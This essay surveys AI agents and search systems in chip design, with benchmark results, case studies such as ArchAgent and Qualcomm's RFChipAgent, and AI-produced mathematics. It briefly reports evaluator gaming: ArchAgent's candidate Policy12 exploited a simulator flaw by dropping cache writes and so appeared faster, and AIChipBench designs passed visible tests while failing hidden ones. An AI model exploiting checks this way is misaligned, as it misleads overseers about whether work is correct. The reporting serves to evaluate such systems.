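Verkor chose which of its designs to publish, so we can't tell from its reports how often an agent fails. Benchmarks are a better way to measure this. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each running from a specification to a physical layout. The agents had to choose the internal organisation of the digital circuits and the topology and transistor sizes of the analog ones. Separate programs then tested the finished layouts. They checked the digital designs for timing and power, among other things, and simulated the analog circuits with the unwanted electrical effects of their wiring.

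There were 396 runs, or two per agent on each task if Wong divided them evenly. Of the final submissions, 25.0% of the digital ones and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified, which would be 72 of 288 and 38 of 108 with an even division.

The failures had three main causes. Agents had trouble predicting how a choice at one stage would affect later stages. They lost working versions or earlier improvements while trying to improve the design further. And they often failed to repair faults even after a tool had diagnosed them. All three problems would be familiar to a human project manager, and none involves a lack of inventiveness. In successful runs, agents substantially improved both architecture and layout.

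Wong also scores how efficiently an agent improves its design. The score averages the quality of the best valid design so far over the whole computing budget, then discounts the average by the share of saved versions that passed the checks. Suppose an agent has nothing valid for half of its budget, then a design of quality 0.8, and 60% of its saved versions pass. If the discount is a simple multiplication, it scores

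0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

An agent that reaches the same quality after a tenth of the budget, with 90% of versions valid, scores 0.65. The measure therefore penalises an agent for producing invalid versions along the way, even if its final design is good.

The better results on analog tasks are surprising, given how long analog design was hard to automate. The analog tasks may have been smaller or easier, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the benchmark also removes two old obstacles, because each task comes with an explicit specification and the evaluator simulates the circuit after layout, when the effects of the wiring are known. The result fits the view that analog design stayed manual largely because the available scores left so much out.

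Success rates also vary considerably with the tasks chosen. On a separate test from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

### What better feedback changes

In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of scoring. They asked four coding agents, built on Sol 5.6, Fable 5.1, Astra 6 and Opus 5.5, to write RTL for circuits that run small language models. Each circuit produces one token at a time and stores intermediate results for later tokens. The agents made 9,136 attempts across the whole benchmark.

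Errors in the stored results are easy to miss. If a circuit stores a result a second time because the next module is busy, the current token is still correct. In a small example that Wang and colleagues built, the stored data first went wrong at step 2, the scores for possible next tokens at step 5, and the chosen token at step 6. The circuit would have passed a test that compared only the first five tokens.

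The experiment varied how much detail the agents received about a failed test. Some were told only that an output was wrong, some were also told that stored data had gone wrong somewhere, and some were given the location of the first wrong value. The final test was the same for all of them. Compared with feedback on outputs alone, giving the exact location raised the share of accepted designs by 25 to 47 percentage points in all 12 combinations of agent and task, and cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Reporting only that stored data had gone wrong helped less than giving the location, again in all 12 combinations.

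The agents did much better because the test results were more detailed, while the tasks, and so their novelty, stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the quality of feedback matters, although it can't show that novelty doesn't matter. It also adds to the rival view as stated so far, because a pass-or-fail score can be fast and accurate and still give an agent little idea of what to fix.

Passing the tests was not a reliable sign that a design worked, either. Across the whole benchmark, 148 designs passed every test the agents could see but failed the hidden ones. When Wang and colleagues tested 69 accepted designs with further sequences and conditions, 45 failed within the same number of steps the original tests had required. When the agents were asked to make a correct circuit at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic, more than a third of the attempts produced a circuit that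 no longer worked.

Wang and colleagues score each agent by multiplying its success rates on the two kinds of task, so an agent that succeeds half the time on each gets 25 out of 100. Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1 scored about 25, and the other two agents scored below 17.

Checking is also slow. One clean round of tests and synthesis on one of the smaller reference circuits takes 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt allows only four rounds. Similarly, Siddharth Garg, a professor at New York University, said in NYU's *DAC 2025* that power, area and congestion are much harder to measure than the rewards that software agents learn from. In *Special Research Session*, Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) studied agents that do research on EDA software itself and found that the bottlenecks were evaluation, orchestration, memory and verification. They regard what remains as mainly a systems problem.

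### An amplifier at Qualcomm

Qualcomm's RFChipAgent works on analog circuits for radio. Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues (2026, *RFChipAgent*) tested it on a low-noise amplifier, which strengthens a faint incoming signal while adding as little noise as possible. The amplifier had to work around 60 GHz, a frequency used for short-range, very fast wireless links. The specification set limits on gain, noise, reflected signal, unevenness across the band, and power.

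The system first searched ten earlier amplifier designs for useful precedents. It then followed a fixed order, choosing the number of stages (two, determined by the power limit of 15 milliwatts), then the transistor arrangement in each stage, and finally the networks that connect the stages. It assembled the circuit from a library of cells with standard connections, much as IBM's programs had relied on standard cards. An optimiser then adjusted 15 quantities, such as transistor sizes, and simulated the circuit after each change.

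Khodkumbhe and colleagues had to take some care over the score. They observe that a plain piece of wire could do deceptively well on the usual summary measures for amplifiers. Their score converts each of the five quantities to a quality Q between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the circuit exactly meets the limit, and takes the harmonic mean:

total = 5 / (1/Q₁ + 1/Q₂ + 1/Q₃ + 1/Q₄ + 1/Q₅)

If four of the qualities are 0.95 and the fifth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.78, but the harmonic mean is 0.35. Perfecting four qualities while neglecting the fifth therefore raises the score very little. Before scoring, the system discards any circuit that might oscillate or whose transistors operate in the wrong range.

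A language model reviews the results between rounds of optimisation. For example, if the optimiser keeps pushing a capacitor toward a negative value, which is physically impossible, the model can suggest removing the capacitor from the circuit. This changes more than component sizes, but it is still a small repair to a familiar design.

Trial 174 met all five limits. The whole run took about two hours and cost an estimated $156.20. Engineers supervised it and had already provided the limits, the precedents, the cell library and the design rules. The process stopped at simulation, before layout, where much of the difficulty in analog design lies. At 60 GHz even short wires affect a circuit considerably, so RFChipAgent has automated less of the project than the paper's phrase "end-to-end" might suggest.

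### What the tool vendors sell

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the software that chip companies use, and in 2026 all three began to market autonomous AI engineers. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. Synopsys planned to make the platform generally available by the end of the year. *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents*, in Design & Reuse, reports Siemens's claim that agents will verify designs and fix them while engineers sleep.

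The vendors mean different things by "autonomous", but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) says that their agents "all answer to older tools". In the published systems too, the agents decide what to run and what to change, while conventional programs do the simulation, synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis. Design Conductor used OpenROAD for VerCore's layout and AMD's Vivado for its FPGA designs, and Qualcomm's agent relied on the established circuit simulator Spectre.

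This division makes sense, because the older programs do these jobs well and provide the scores that limit the agents' mistakes. In *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, a position paper from the startup Nova Silicon, Li (2026) predicts that language models will gradually replace the hand-written rules inside such tools, but still expects to keep the simulators.

Their archives give the vendors and large chip companies an advantage over everyone else. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, argues that real designs mostly stay inside the companies that made them, and reports that OpenAI and Synopsys are developing models for chip design. Garg likewise attributes part of chip design's lag behind software engineering to a lack of public data. If they are right, agents may do better inside these companies than public benchmarks suggest, at least on work that resembles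 past projects.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much bigger project than any of these, and it did reach a factory. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled it in June 2026 as a chip for running trained language models. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company credits close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. It also credits its own models, which it says sped up "parts of the design and optimization process", but it doesn't say which parts.

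OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports. Tom's Hardware, however, found the extent of AI's role unclear and pointed out that Broadcom also saves time by reusing its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

The nine-month figure also depends on when the count starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratory and tested the chip, date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware gives 18 to 24 months as typical for designing such a chip from scratch. Nine months is at most half of that, while 16 months is 11% to 33% shorter. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the typical figure may not include hiring a team. Without a similar project that did not use AI, nobody can tell how much of the time saved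 was due to the models.

The public accounts are clearer about what people did. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity, among other things. Richard Ho, the head of OpenAI's hardware program, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the team had optimised the architecture around the calculations, memory movement, networking and serving patterns that matter most for its models. Choosing those priorities required knowing what OpenAI's customers do with its models and guessing what they will do in a few years.

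### What people kept

| Project | What people decided or supplied | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | The instruction set, the five stages, the speed and cycle limits, a reference simulator | Proposal, RTL, tests, timing repair and layout, using existing tools |
| VerTQ | The algorithm, the device and clock speed, the number formats, which errors to ignore | Architecture, detailed specification, RTL, tests and FPGA layout, using existing tools |
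| Qualcomm's amplifier | The five limits, ten precedents, a cell library and design rules | Choosing and assembling the circuit, then sizing it with an optimiser |
| Jalapeño | The workloads to design for, the core design, reusable logic from Broadcom | Unnamed parts of design and optimisation |

Very little in the middle column is radical. Anyone who has taken a course in processor design could have suggested a limit on cycles per instruction. When Verkor ordered an encryption circuit, it told the agent that only throughput mattered, not power or area. No simulation could have produced that simple instruction, because it depends on what the customer wants the circuit for. The work left to people in these projects was mostly deciding what counts as a good design.

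Another of Verkor's designs supports this reading. The company asked its agent to modify an existing network switch so that it would add up numbers from several computers as their data passed through. Although this was an incremental change to a known design, the instructions were far longer than those for VerTQ, a circuit with no known predecessor. They specified the packet format, the buffers, and which data should go first when several packets were waiting. For VerTQ, a paper and working software already defined the right answer, while the customer had to decide the details of the switch. Two projects from one company prove little, but if novelty determined how much people have to contribute, VerTQ should have needed the longer instructions.

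Li also attributes the difference to how well engineers can define a problem. According to Li, choosing transistor sizes is easy to state formally, but choosing a topology or architecture, or refining a specification, usually isn't. Li also counts placement and routing as poorly defined, which is hard to reconcile with software having done both for decades.

Poor specification doesn't explain all the work that stayed with people. The first Design Conductor had an explicit speed target and still needed experienced architects to guide it. Most submissions to IC-Atlas failed although the tasks were well defined. These weaknesses look more like a lack of skill, and Verkor's progress between December and April suggests that better models and software can reduce them quickly. Apart from VerTQ and perhaps Jalapeño, nobody asked the agents for anything very new, so these cases can't show how the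 agents would handle a design that needs a new principle.

People also kept the final review of both routine and unusual designs. Mistakes that reach the factory are expensive, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the designs that passed an agent's tests failed new ones. As long as that can happen, a company has good reason to have its engineers check designs before manufacturing.

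## Has AI produced new kinds of chip design, or only better versions of old ones?

The agents that Verkor, Qualcomm and others built mostly produced familiar kinds of circuits. Other groups have used AI to look for unprecedented designs, including rules for managing a processor's memory and metal shapes for radio chips. Some of the results are clearly new, but whether any of them is radical depends on how "radical" is defined.

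### Choosing what to keep in a cache

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor as long as carrying out hundreds of instructions. Processors therefore keep copies of some data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. When the cache is full and new data arrives, the cache replacement policy determines which old data to discard.

A common policy, least recently used (LRU), discards the item that the program has gone longest without using. This fails when a program loops over slightly more data than the cache can hold. Suppose a cache holds two items and a program requests A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C. LRU always discards the item that the program needs next, so all nine requests go to main memory. If the order of requests were known in advance, a policy could discard the item whose next use is furthest away, and the cache could serve three of the nine requests.

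Real policies have to guess when a program will next use each piece of data. Mockingjay (2022) records which instruction requested the data and uses that instruction's past behaviour to predict how long the program will go before using the data again. It discards the data with the longest predicted wait. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that new policies usually beat the previous best by 1–3%, and that each one took several researchers a long time to develop. The best policies already reach about 90% of the optimal hit rate on the standard tests, so there is little room for improvement.

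### How AlphaEvolve searches

ArchAgent, a system from Google and Berkeley, searches for better policies with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's general tool for evolving programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores.
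2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and background material.
3. Gemini language models propose edits to the code.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the new version to the database and returns to step 2.

The database keeps some programs because they differ from the rest, so that the search doesn't settle on one early idea. In older evolutionary systems, people had to hand-write the rules for altering a candidate. A language model can instead alter candidates using what it has learned about the subject. When Novikov and colleagues removed either the evolutionary database or the background material, the results got clearly worse.

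Better suggestions also make slower tests practical. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions, so each test had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. In the formula for the expected wait, a higher chance of success γ makes up for a longer test time t.

Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, which they say puts any task that requires manual experiments out of scope. Defining the "What?" can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that these experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions.

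### The policies ArchAgent found

ArchAgent writes each candidate policy as code inside ChampSim, a program that simulates a processor's memory system. ChampSim replays a recorded program and reports how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The full competition test takes more than 12 hours for some recordings, so Gupta and colleagues used runs of up to an hour during the search and saved the full test for promising candidates.

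On SPEC 2006, a set of programs that cache researchers have studied heavily, the search lasted 18 days. The winner, Policy31, ran 8.0% faster than LRU when the processor also fetched some data in advance, while Mockingjay ran 7.0% faster. The gain over Mockingjay is therefore

1.080 / 1.070 ≈ 1.009, or 0.9%.

Two additions account for most of it. One makes the cache more reluctant to admit new data when too many requests are already missing. The other, "Hawks and Doves", counts up to three uses of each piece of data and adjusts Mockingjay's prediction:

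adjusted wait = predicted wait − (uses × bonus)

Suppose the bonus is 2 per recorded use. Data X has a predicted wait of 10 and three recorded uses, while data Y has a predicted wait of 7 and none. Mockingjay would discard X, but Policy31 reduces X's wait to 4 and discards Y. Counting uses is an old idea in cache design, but this way of combining the count with a prediction is new.

ArchAgent did better on recordings of programs from Google's data centres, which it ran on a simulated processor with four cores. After two days it had produced Policy62, which was 8.2% faster than LRU. SHiP, the best earlier policy on these programs, was 2.9% faster than LRU, and Gupta and colleagues report the difference, 5.3%. ArchAgent started from Mockingjay's code but removed all its main parts and arrived at something close to SHiP. One important change is that Policy62 updates its predictions at every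 access, while SHiP waits until data leaves the cache and then checks whether the program ever used it.

The gain was larger on the programs for which people had done less design work. Mockingjay, which its designers had developed on programs like those in SPEC, was 9.5% slower than LRU on Google's programs. Part of the 5.3% gain therefore reflects the lack of strong human designs for those programs. Gupta and colleagues also ran the final test on the same 11 programs they had used in the search, only for longer, so the gain on other programs could be smaller.

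ArchAgent's two-day search for Policy62 ran "without human intervention", as the abstract says, but the project as a whole relied on people. They supplied the goal, the simulator, the test programs, Mockingjay's code, summaries of earlier research and a 48-kilobyte limit on the policy's own storage. They also penalised long programs, because the models kept writing policies that were too complicated to understand or build. Afterwards, they checked by hand that the winning policies could work as hardware. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying higher-level ideas and the model developing the finer details.

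An early run exposed a flaw in the evaluator. ChampSim does not allow a policy to skip the cache when the processor writes data, but compiling the simulator for speed removed the only check that enforced this rule. A candidate named Policy12 skipped the cache on writes, and the written data was lost. This saved the simulated memory a lot of work, so Policy12 seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%, about four times Policy31's real gain. A processor built this way would lose data, but ChampSim could not detect the problem because it tracks only timing and does not compute the program's results.

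Nobody has built a chip with these policies. ChampSim doesn't estimate how much silicon they would need or whether they would slow the clock, so a 0.9% gain could disappear in a physical design.

Gupta and colleagues also had ArchAgent tune 13 constants in Policy31 separately for each SPEC program. This took less than eight days and added another 1.5%, more than the new logic had added. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is easier to tune a policy for one program than to design one that works well for all of them. But it shows how little new logic can add on a problem people have studied for decades.

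### A harder competition

Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent v2*, worked on prefetching, in which the processor guesses what data a program will need and fetches it ahead of time. They targeted a 2026 competition that allowed a separate prefetcher at each of three cache levels. ArchAgent made little progress when it changed all three at once, because an improvement at one level could cancel a gain at another. The team therefore had it evolve the prefetchers one level at a time, starting with the cache closest to the processor, and then adjust all three together.

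They also automated one check that people had done by hand. Each candidate now had to include a function that calculated how much storage the design used, and the system rejected those over the limit without running hours of simulation on them. People still checked the final design.

After two months, the resulting prefetchers were 3.8% faster than the competition's starting design and 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the human-designed winner. The final test included programs that the search had not used, so it was a stronger test than the one for Policy62. On a single core with limited memory bandwidth, the gain over the starting design was 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. With several cores, BertiGO was about 1.5% better. ArchAgent used multi-core simulations only in the last stage because they were so slow.

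The first search produced more than 12,000 candidates, and about half contributed nothing. The best score rose over time, but the average candidate did not get better. Much of the improvement came from selecting among many mediocre suggestions, which is possible only when scoring takes little enough computation to be repeated thousands of times.

Gonzalez and colleagues had a language model classify each change that led to the best design from that search. It labelled 65% of them "architectural", meaning they altered the design's structure, not just its settings. But the researchers say the prefetchers have "limited novelty" and describe language models as good at combining ideas from different fields. A program can restructure a design extensively using only principles that experts already know.

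Google has also put at least one AlphaEvolve circuit into a chip. Novikov and colleagues had the system revise the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. It removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, though ordinary synthesis software independently found the same improvement. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind gives no figures for the saving and does not say whether this is the same circuit, so Dean's description isn't good evidence of a new kind of design.

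### Radio circuits with unfamiliar shapes

The strangest-looking AI designs are for radio chips. At very high frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal determines how it stores energy and how it filters or transmits signals. Engineers usually start from a template, such as a spiral for an inductor, and adjust its dimensions.

Inverse design starts from the required behaviour instead and has a computer search for a shape that produces it. The computer divides an area into small squares, or pixels, and each one either has metal or doesn't. With n pixels there are 2^n possible shapes. A team at the University of Southern California (USC) puts the number for one component at 10^324, which corresponds to

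n = 324 / log₁₀(2) ≈ 1,076 pixels.

Most of these shapes are useless, but templates cover only a tiny fraction of the useful ones.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses machine learning to search this space. In a study published in *Nature Communications*, the group used deep learning to produce shapes that look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The group later extended the method to whole circuits. *End to end RFIC topology synthesis and design* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning program that chooses the arrangement and sizes of the circuit's parts, and a deep-learning program that designs the metal structures connecting them. Together they produce a layout ready for manufacturing.

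The group has had circuits manufactured, including power amplifiers that work between 30 and 120 GHz, and has measured them. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, says that the AI's layouts outperform human designs. Electronics For You says more cautiously that they matched the work of experienced engineers and did better in some cases. Either result is impressive because design in this field has depended on years of personal experience.

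USC's Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi got similar results without machine learning (Gruet, 2026, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*). Their program starts with an ordinary shape such as a spiral and changes pixels at random. After each change it simulates the circuit, keeps the change if performance improved, and otherwise reverses it. This method is even simpler than the annealing IBM used in 1983, which sometimes kept a worse arrangement. Chenna calculated that producing enough examples to train a neural network would have taken decades.

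Tower Semiconductor manufactured the USC designs with a standard process. They include power amplifiers with more than 30% efficiency and a low-noise amplifier whose stages look wrong by textbook standards. The program works on up to seven layers of metal, while the earlier Princeton shapes used one. Chenna and Hashemi say the method takes days or weeks instead of six months to a year, and that they can't explain why the shapes work. These claims come from the university that did the research, but the researchers had working chips to measure.

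The USC program proposes changes blindly, with no knowledge of radio design and no past examples. It still reached shapes that Hashemi, after nearly 30 years in the field, says are better than those he could design himself. The success of such a simple program suggests that novelty is not the main barrier to automation. It succeeded because the simulator's scores stay accurate for shapes that nobody has tried, since the same equations of electromagnetism govern a spiral and a random-looking patch of metal. A slightly better shape also gets a slightly better score, so the program can build on small improvements.

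However, a shape that nobody can explain may not involve a new principle. The amplifier still has the same purpose, and engineers judge it by the same measures. In Henderson and Clark's terms, many of these designs are closest to modular innovation, because the concept behind one component has changed but its role in the circuit has not. Human inventions such as the systolic array also gave engineers an idea they could apply elsewhere. The USC designers have no such idea to pass on, so they must run another search for the next specification.

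Researchers are now trying to interpret the shapes. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) tests whether language models can read a pixelated structure as an equivalent circuit and use that reading to repair a design with a few small edits. According to the paper, this is the first known attempt. If it works, engineers could draw general lessons from individual designs.

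Language models that design radio circuits directly have so far produced much more conventional designs. In *TACS-RF* (Nagulu 2026), a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 used commercial design tools to design a 240 to 251 GHz transmitter from standard types of oscillator, amplifier, frequency doubler and antenna. In simulation, the transmitter produced about 3 to 4 milliwatts (5.1 to 6.3 dBm) from 361 milliwatts of electrical power. The project was demanding, and the agent completed it only "semi-autonomously", but the difficulty came from the high frequency, not from a new kind of circuit.

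### New analog topologies

AnalogGenie is an AI system for finding new analog circuit topologies, one of the tasks that can separate novelty from how hard a result is to score. Tom's Hardware describes it as a GPT-style model, meaning it learns from existing circuits and then builds new ones piece by piece, as a language model writes text.

A program can easily produce a topology that nobody has drawn before, since connecting a few dozen transistors at random will usually do it. Producing one that works and is better than known circuits at something is harder. Tom's Hardware mentions no AnalogGenie circuit that anyone has manufactured, and analog simulations before layout omit much of what goes wrong on a real chip. AnalogGenie is therefore weaker evidence of useful invention than the measured radio circuits.

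Other results suggest that the general approach is sound. In Wong's IC-Atlas, where agents chose their own topologies, about a third of the analog submissions passed, though a topology could pass without being new. Zewe (2026), in *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster*, reports that MIT researchers trained a small model to design analog circuits at least as well as the largest language models do. So AI is starting to propose analog topologies while engineers still do much routine analog layout by hand. One would expect the opposite order if novelty were the main barrier, so this fits the view that scoring matters more. The evidence for this view will remain thin until more of these circuits are manufactured.

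### The automated processor of 2023

In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that a program had designed a complete RISC-V processor in about five hours. They gave the program examples of inputs and the outputs that a correct processor should produce, and it searched for a circuit that matched them. It had no RTL code or description of the processor's parts to work from.

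The program treated each output bit as a function f of the input bits. It can split any such function on one input x:

f = (x AND f₁) OR (NOT x AND f₀)

Here f₁ is what remains of the function when x is 1, and f₀ is what remains when x is 0. Splitting on every input in this way would give an astronomically large circuit. To keep it small, the program tested the remaining functions on sampled inputs and merged those that appeared to be the same. It kept splitting until the estimated error was extremely low.

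The team had the processor manufactured, and it ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of an Intel 486SX from 1991. The researchers said the program had discovered the von Neumann architecture by itself, because its circuit contained recognisable control and arithmetic units. In a von Neumann machine, instructions and data sit in the same memory, and a control unit steps through the instructions. The claim is weaker than it sounds because the examples came from an instruction set that people had designed for such machines, so much of the architecture was implicit in the behaviour the program had to reproduce.

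The program derived the circuit in a new way, but the resulting processor was conventional. The same is true of later projects. By 2025 the group had extended the method to a processor that carries out several instructions at once, and compared its performance to that of Arm's Cortex-A53, a 2012 design. The group then moved toward language models and agents for designing chips. Verkor took the same approach, and its agents also produced a conventional processor. These projects greatly reduced the human work of designing a known type of machine, but none of them set out to find a different type.

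### Transistors and manufacturing processes

New transistors and manufacturing processes are a harder test because their final evaluation happens in a factory. AI mostly has a narrower role here. In *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, machine learning chooses the dimensions of a transistor made from a semiconductor sheet only a few atoms thick. The researchers simulated 300 versions in detail and trained a model to predict a transistor's electrical behaviour from its dimensions. They then used that model to predict the behaviour of 30,000 more versions, and trained a second model on the results to find dimensions that would produce a desired behaviour.

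This saves a lot of slow simulation, but people had already conceived the device and chosen its material and structure. In the terms used for chip layouts, the work is design-space search applied to a new kind of device. The 30,000 extra examples also contain no new physical evidence, so if the first model is inaccurate for some range of dimensions, the second model learns its errors.

Lam Research, which makes machines for etching chips, compared people and algorithms in a study published in *Nature* in 2023. Its researchers simulated an etching process and assigned a cost to each experiment, as in a real factory. Experienced engineers made faster progress at the start, when the results were far from the target, but the algorithms cost much less near the end, when the results had to meet tight tolerances. Having an expert begin and an algorithm finish halved the total cost compared with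 using experts alone.

The Lam result is some of the best evidence for the usual claim. The goal, simulator and scoring stayed the same throughout, so differences in scoring can't explain why people did better early on. People could use their knowledge of physics and chemistry to make good guesses before they had much data, while the algorithms had to learn from expensive experiments. However, the algorithms were statistical optimisers, and a language model that has read about plasma etching might start from a much better position.

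AI can also improve the evaluator. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a chipmaking company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software run several times faster. The software simulates how a pattern will print on a wafer, and the speedup lets the company run much larger simulations. Faster software is not a new manufacturing process, but it may let engineers or AI search for one with fewer physical tests.

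### How radical are these designs?

The three properties from the table of design tasks separate these cases fairly well. As before, the ratings are judgements.

| Case | Is the method new? | Is the gain large? | Did people fix the goal and its measure? | Built and measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAgent's cache policies | Partly: new rules, known mechanisms | No on SPEC (0.9%), moderate on Google's programs (5.3%) | Yes: speed, within a storage limit | No |
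| ArchAgent v2's prefetchers | Slightly: new combinations | No: 0.3% over the human winner | Yes: the competition's score | No |
| Princeton's radio circuits | Yes, in shape and sometimes in topology | In some cases | Yes: standard radio measures | Yes |
| USC's radio circuits | Yes, in shape | Yes, according to the researchers | Yes: standard radio measures | Yes |
| AnalogGenie's topologies | Yes, in arrangement | Not known | Mostly: simulated performance | Not known |
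| The 2023 processor | Only in how the program derived it | No: similar to a 1991 chip | Yes: RISC-V behaviour | Yes |
| The ultra-thin transistor | No: only the dimensions | Not known | Yes: electrical targets | No |

The radio circuits have the best claim to be radical if the definition is based on novelty. None of the seven cases clearly meets Dahlin and Behrens's definition, which also requires wide influence, but most are too recent for anyone to judge their influence. The fourth column hardly varies because people chose the problem and the measure of success in every case. None of these projects led to an important use that nobody had planned, whereas the first commercial microprocessor did. A search that keeps only designs that score well on the original measure has no way to find such a use.

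Researchers in the field interpret this record differently. Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that ArchAgent's policies were a "first sign of life" for language models designing genuinely new logic. He has a good case, because earlier evolutionary programs for cache policies could only tune numbers within a structure that people had fixed. ArchAgent's Policy62 ended up with a different structure from the code it started with, though it resembled another known policy.

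Igor Markov is more doubtful about AI in chip design generally. He said the key question is "whether something that works in five cases works in general", and whether it allows engineers to innovate. ArchAgent v2 partly answers this, since nearly the same team applied the method to a second problem and won again. But they had to reorganise the search first, the margin was small, and the result was worse than the human design on several cores. Human designs don't always generalise either, as Mockingjay's failure on Google's programs shows. A stronger test would run one unchanged system on many design problems that its developers had not chosen, and report failures as well as successes.

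## Do mathematics, drugs and proteins show the same order?

In chip design, work that needs a new method often also lacks a quick and accurate score, so it is hard to tell whether the novelty or the missing score holds AI back. Mathematics and drug development help separate the two. An open problem in mathematics may need an idea nobody has had, but a computer can check even an enormous proof in about a day. A new drug may differ from an old one by only a few atoms, but its maker still has to wait years for clinical trials. If novelty determines the order of automation, AI should help with slightly altered drugs well before it proves famous conjectures, whereas mathematics should come first if quick, accurate scoring matters more.

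### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. It applies the same rules to a routine lemma and a completely new argument, so novelty doesn't make the check less reliable, whereas it can make a simulation less reliable when engineers model an unfamiliar kind of transistor. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

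*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months of 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. For the top 300, *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes the same analysis as crediting 88 of the year's 95 solutions to AI systems or people working with them, and the other seven to people working without AI. Ranking by mentions favours problems that are old and easy to state, but it prevents anyone from counting only the problems that AI solved.

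djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share matters because a single exception refutes a claim about all objects of some kind, and a program can look for one by trying many candidates, much as it searches for a good chip layout, while a proof has to cover every case, usually infinitely many. If most of AI's successes were counterexamples, they would be little evidence that it can find new arguments.

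Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give almost the same share, 78 of 372, for a set of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, using on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The number of full solutions is then

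0.63 × 372 ≈ 234, or about 6% of 4,000.

The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress also had checkable answers. Checkability explains why a company can try thousands of problems at once and keep the successes, but not why the model solved some problems and not others. Some were harder, and needing a newer idea probably makes a problem harder.

Checking was also incomplete, as only 42% of the results came with a full Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in advanced mathematics.

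### How new were the ideas?

One result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The values of s that make the function zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros in question have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of this strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry none has one below 1/8.

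This limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. The new bound is roughly x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would give roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, these bounds are about 10^21 and 10^12, respectively.

The mathematician Tim Santens had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Yet Leech and colleagues tentatively rate its originality as low. The paper proves a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain divisors, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In the terms used for chip designs, the gain was very large but the method was only partly new.

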